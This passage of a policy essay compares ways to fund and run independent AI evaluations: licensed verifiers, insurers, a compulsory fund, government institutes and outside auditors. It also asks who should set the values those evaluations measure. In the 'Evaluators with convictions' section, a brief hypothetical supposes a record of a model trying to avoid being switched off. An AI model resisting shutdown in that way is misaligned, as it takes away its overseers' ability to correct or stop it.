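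The focus on catastrophe also leaves out many other harms. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, with at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake. A chatbot that gave people bad medical advice one at a time wouldn't qualify, however many it harmed. Legislators may reasonably start with the worst risks, but if these laws create most of the demand for evaluation, evaluators will hire and train people for those risks and have little capacity for anything else.

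### Insurers with their own money at stake

The Institute for Law & AI proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses its own capital if it underestimates a developer's risk, whereas an auditor that makes the same mistake has already been paid.

Shopping around does less harm when the evaluator is an insurer. If five honest insurers estimate a developer's expected losses, the lowest estimate will on average be 1.16 standard errors too low, just as the best of five ratings will on average be too high. But the insurer that made the lowest estimate has to pay the claims, so it will soon learn to charge a margin for error or to look more closely before it quotes. The developer still chooses the insurer and pays for the evaluation through its premium, but both facts matter less than they do with an auditor.

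Insurers have made other technologies safer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of American fire codes. In 1896, fire underwriters founded the association that became the main author of those codes. Car insurers later paid for the crash-test ratings that influenced how manufacturers design cars. A few insurers have begun to do similar work on AI. Munich Re, for instance, evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance.

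An insurer only has a reason to measure harms it might have to pay for, though. Its expected payout for one kind of harm is roughly

p × q × min(D, L)

where p is the chance that the harm occurs, q is the chance that somebody sues and wins, D is the damage and L is the most the policy will pay.

An insurer might cover a chatbot for up to $50 million. If the chatbot's error kills a patient, causing $10 million in damage, and half of such families sue and win, the insurer expects to pay $5 million per death, so it will want tests for errors like that. If the chatbot gives slightly worse advice to 10 million people and costs each of them $5, the total damage is five times as large, but hardly anybody sues over $5. The insurer expects to pay almost nothing unless lawyers combine the claims. If the chatbot helps to cause a $100 billion disaster, the insurer pays only its $50 million limit, or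 0.05% of the damage. The insurer also has little reason to test for unfairness that victims can't detect, such as a biased hiring score, because they are very unlikely to sue and win.

Insurers would leave the choice of values to liability law and to whoever writes the exclusions in their policies. CSIS concedes that insurers aren't democratically accountable and needn't consider any public interest beyond their own losses, but it replies that legislation has often been politically impossible or obsolete by the time it passed.

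Many insurers want to avoid AI altogether, which is a more immediate difficulty. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers asked in 2026 to exclude it from their policies, and state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Firms including the AI Underwriting Company sell specialist cover, but only up to $25–50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has cover for only about $300 million. A law requiring far more cover than that couldn't force insurers to sell it.

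Insurers are retreating partly because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. CSIS therefore wants governments to license IVOs, so that insurers can rely on their findings. Freedman and Hadfield also expect verification to come before insurance. If they're right, insurance can't yet replace independent evaluators, because insurers need the evaluators' work.

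Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it gives mixed support. CSIS credits cyber insurers with deciding what corporate security looked like in practice, but writes that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never developed a way to verify what customers told them.

### Assigned evaluators and a compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Each company would pay a compulsory fee, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. A separate administrator would assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, whatever they found. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't ask for a different one in the hope of a better result.

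Evaluators would compete for each job by submitting a plan that stated the question, the version of the system, the people it might affect and the methods. The administrator would compare prices only among plans that were good enough. It would also keep a reserve for repeating and extending evaluations. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto this follow-up work, which resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat.

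The proposal covers products as well as frontier models. If a company built a tutoring app on another company's model, the fund would assign an evaluator that knew about education. Schools, teachers and parents would receive findings about the app, with the developer's trade secrets removed.

Of all the proposals, this one deals most directly with evaluators' dependence on their clients. The two precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite offer limited support, because neither is a fund that assigns private evaluators. Fees fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American auditors, but companies still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their trials, but a public agency does the reviewing. Gujarat is a closer precedent, but the money there came from a research project rather than from the plants.

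Voluntary funds have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the company to keep contributing. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust is legally separate from Meta, but it still needs Meta to replenish it.

A common fund would also leave evaluators with a repeat customer to please, the fund's administrator. If the administrator cared mostly about biological weapons, evaluators would tend to propose evaluations of that risk. Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this with fixed terms, published rules and a committee to oversee assignments. They would have legislators define which risks and uses need evaluation, and standards bodies define the requirements. A value would still go unmeasured if the law left it out or if nobody had a sound method for measuring it.

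Most of the bodies the scheme depends on don't exist yet, and none of the laws and bills in the table above appears to create such a fund.

### Testing by government

A government institute has no clients, so it can't lose business by publishing a harsh report. There may also be too few frontier developers to justify building a private market for evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that with roughly five such companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry created from scratch. It added that any government testing requirement would be only as strong as the ability of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to keep up with every release.

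According to Hashim and colleagues, Congress is considering the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The government could charge developers for this work, as the FDA does, so limited public money need not prevent it. Hiring qualified staff on government salaries may be harder.

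An institute without clients can still fail to measure the right things. For years the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems without checking whether they worked equally well for different groups. It began checking after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe this case in *Outsider Oversight* and also note that the FDA had largely relied on companies' own limited data when it assessed medical AI.

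Politicians can also direct a public institute's attention. For instance, officials changed their wording on "woke AI" three times within about a year. A government tester would have had to rewrite its neutrality test each time or ignore its superiors. For reasons like this, Kalkar and colleagues think it may be wise to insulate the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts. They point out that this body needn't be part of the government. The non-profit ABET, for example, accredits American engineering degrees.

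Political direction of a public institute can be legitimate, since voters may want a new government to change what the institute tests. But officials may also quietly drop a measurement because its results embarrass them, so the institute should at least have to publish what it has stopped measuring and why.

### Outsiders with a right to look

Gender Shades was an audit of face recognition that no face-recognition company commissioned. Raji and colleagues argue that outside audits like this have produced some of the most striking evidence of harm from algorithms, in areas from hiring to child welfare, while legislators have concentrated on audits that companies control.

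Company-controlled audits mostly serve customers and regulators. A firm that makes policing software considers what the police want, but the people the police watch may want something else. Internal auditors can also end up measuring whatever is easiest to measure. Critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of promoting their work on fairness while neglecting harder questions about privacy, misinformation and whether the products worked. Outside auditors can choose to examine questions that the company would rather avoid.

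Outsiders often can't get the data they need, and they may face retaliation. Raji and colleagues therefore list access and legal immunity among the features a good audit system might need. They also want clear standards, auditors who are chosen and paid independently, and published results. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from large platforms if they can show the request is necessary and proportionate, though the platform may suggest other data instead. Raji and colleagues criticised the act for limiting this right to academics, which excludes journalists and campaigners.

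American legislators have so far been more interested in protecting invited evaluators than uninvited ones. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have made licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Uninvited researchers are more likely to need such protection, since the company never agreed to the test. But immunity would leave a company with little recourse against a careless report that ruined a sound product. A narrower rule could protect only researchers who publish their methods and give the company a chance to reply.

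Outside evaluators may leave gaps because they study what interests them and what a university, newsroom or foundation will fund. None of the outside evaluations that Reuel and colleagues counted covered working conditions in data labelling. Guaranteed access might help, but outsiders would still have no duty to check the following year whether conditions had improved.

Companies can also exploit an outsider's method. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised that it was "100% accurate" across demographic groups by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim left out the source of Clearview's face photographs, which was the subject of several legal actions.

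### Who should choose the values

Changing who hires the evaluator doesn't settle what the evaluator should measure.

| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who picks the values | What would go unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Government sets outcomes, verifiers propose metrics | Everyday harms, if the law covers only catastrophes |
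| Insurers | The insurer, which the developer picks | The developer, through premiums | Liability law and policy wording | Harms nobody sues over, and losses above the limit |
| Common fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Legislators and standards bodies | Values outside the law or without a sound method |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers or developers | Officials and politicians | Whatever officials overlook or avoid |
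| Outside researchers | The researchers themselves | Universities, newsrooms, foundations | The researchers and their funders | Whatever they lack the interest, money or access to study |

Legislators have the best claim to make choices that bind everybody, because voters can remove them. Kalkar and colleagues want legislators to decide which systems need independent evaluation by asking, among other things, how severe and reversible the harm could be, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether those people can contest a decision. These criteria would cover both a tool that wrongly cuts off welfare payments and one that could help make a weapon. But legislators would still have to say how to weigh these harms against each other, and they usually leave that to somebody else by using phrases such as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

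In a survey by Fathom, 56% of Americans trusted "independent subject matter experts" to develop guardrails for AI. Fathom promotes expert verifiers, so it has an interest in that result, and "guardrails" is a broad term. Experts can estimate how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice, but they have no special authority on whether preventing it is worth refusing other people's harmless questions.

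Standards bodies are well suited to the technical part. They worked well for fire codes, perhaps because almost everyone wants to prevent fires and the remaining questions are mostly about materials and exits. People agree less about fairness, so a committee that writes a formula for it is also making a moral choice, and its membership matters a great deal. California's SB 813 requires its working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It requires the state to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", and doesn't guarantee them seats in the working groups.

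Public deliberation would include the people affected by the results. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a one-page outline of the IVO model on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, calls for the government to set outcomes using "democratic feedback from the public". It doesn't explain how to collect that feedback, and it describes AI as "poorly suited to governance by non-experts".

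The two statements are compatible if the public debates definitions and experts build the tests. A randomly chosen group of citizens could discuss whether a hiring tool should pass the same share of each group, or pass equally qualified people at the same rate whatever their group, but they couldn't easily check the scoring code. The Americans surveyed by Alexander and colleagues wanted scrutiny of some biases that no law is likely to cover, so deliberation could add values that legislators miss. But they tended to accept stereotypes they already believed. A majority may be a poor judge of what is fair to a minority, so a deliberative panel would need members from the groups at risk.

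Open competition among evaluators avoids the need to agree on one set of values. Gloo can publish a Christian benchmark, somebody else can publish a Buddhist or secular one, and customers can use the one that fits their own values. The European Union took a similar approach to ESG ratings when it required raters to disclose their methods without imposing one. Competition suits tests of how a chatbot discusses prayer or forgiveness, where a single official answer would be oppressive. However, a test for a particular viewpoint gets built only if customers or a donor will pay for it, and a seller that declares its viewpoint can still rig the test in favour of its own products.

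Competition works much less well when the person who picks a rating isn't the one harmed if it is wrong. A parent who chooses a chatbot for its religious outlook lives with the choice, but a job applicant has no say in which definition of fairness an employer uses to rate its hiring tool, and the employer has a strong incentive to pick one the tool already meets. The case for leaving values to the market is therefore strongest for a product's outlook and weakest for harm to people who never chose the product. Those people need rules made by a body accountable to them, which in practice is usually a legislature.

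Children complicate this division, because their parents choose for them. Large-scale persuasion also complicates it, because if most people used chatbots that nudged them towards one political party, those who used other chatbots would have to live with the election result too.

### Evaluators with convictions

Evaluators' own values can also affect their conclusions, even without a financial incentive and regardless of who officially chooses the criteria. For example, if a record shows a model trying to avoid being switched off, an evaluator who expects AI to end in disaster may see an early warning, while one who thinks such fears are hype may see a model imitating science fiction.

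Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a conflict of interest alongside the financial kind. They accept that evaluators have opinions about AI, but ask that those opinions not decide the findings in advance. An evaluator should state any moral choices openly, write down the plan before testing, justify later changes, and keep a record that connects each finding to its evidence. Writing down the plan first is particularly useful because it stops an evaluator from trying several definitions of harm and reporting the one that gives the expected answer, though it doesn't help if the plan itself is biased.

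Disclosure and recusal can deal with conflicts from shares and job offers, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. They leave the remedy to further research. Barring everyone with strong views about AI would exclude much of the field. The July FRONTIER text doesn't help much either, since it defines an IVO's independence as independence from the AI industry.

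A regulator could measure part of the problem fairly cheaply by giving the same evidence to human evaluators with opposing views, much as Khan and Hadfield-Menell had five automated scorers mark identical responses. Readers could trust a finding more if the evaluators agreed on it. If they disagreed, the regulator could publish both conclusions and the assumption behind the disagreement.

Kalkar and colleagues think that catastrophic risk gets too much attention compared with everyday harm. They call the people who prioritize it an "ideological camp", a label those people could also apply to them. Careful procedure can't settle which risks matter more, which is a good reason not to let evaluators on either side decide.

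### A finding of "insufficient evidence"

An evaluator that must report a pass or a fail will sometimes have to guess. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding and reports to separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess. PwC's hiring audit, for example, could have reported the impact ratios and stated that there was insufficient evidence on whether the tool treated equally qualified people alike, so that readers knew the question was open.

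The finding is also meant to stop companies from gaining by withholding information. If missing records led to a pass by default, a company with something to hide would have an incentive to withhold its records. In one case, Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software company for data about its own algorithmic system and failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely records.

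But the new finding removes this incentive only if it hurts. Suppose that failing an evaluation would cost a company $10 million in lost business and a finding of insufficient evidence would cost it $2 million. A company that hands over its records and has a probability f of failing expects to lose f × $10 million. Withholding them costs $2 million for certain, so it does better by withholding whenever

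f > 2/10, or 20%

The companies most likely to fail an evaluation would have the most reason to hide their records. To deter a company that is certain it would fail, the consequences of a finding of insufficient evidence must be at least as severe as those of failing. A regulator could do this by refusing approval in both cases, much as the ESG rater FTSE Russell assumes the worst about figures a company doesn't report.

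Treating missing evidence as a failure would be unfair to a company that had handed over everything and was using its AI for something nobody yet knows how to measure. An evaluator should therefore have to say why the evidence is missing. If the company withheld it, the regulator can treat the result as a failure. If the evidence doesn't exist, the regulator can order the company to start collecting it. If no sound method exists, the company isn't at fault, and the regulator or the common fund could pay somebody to develop one.
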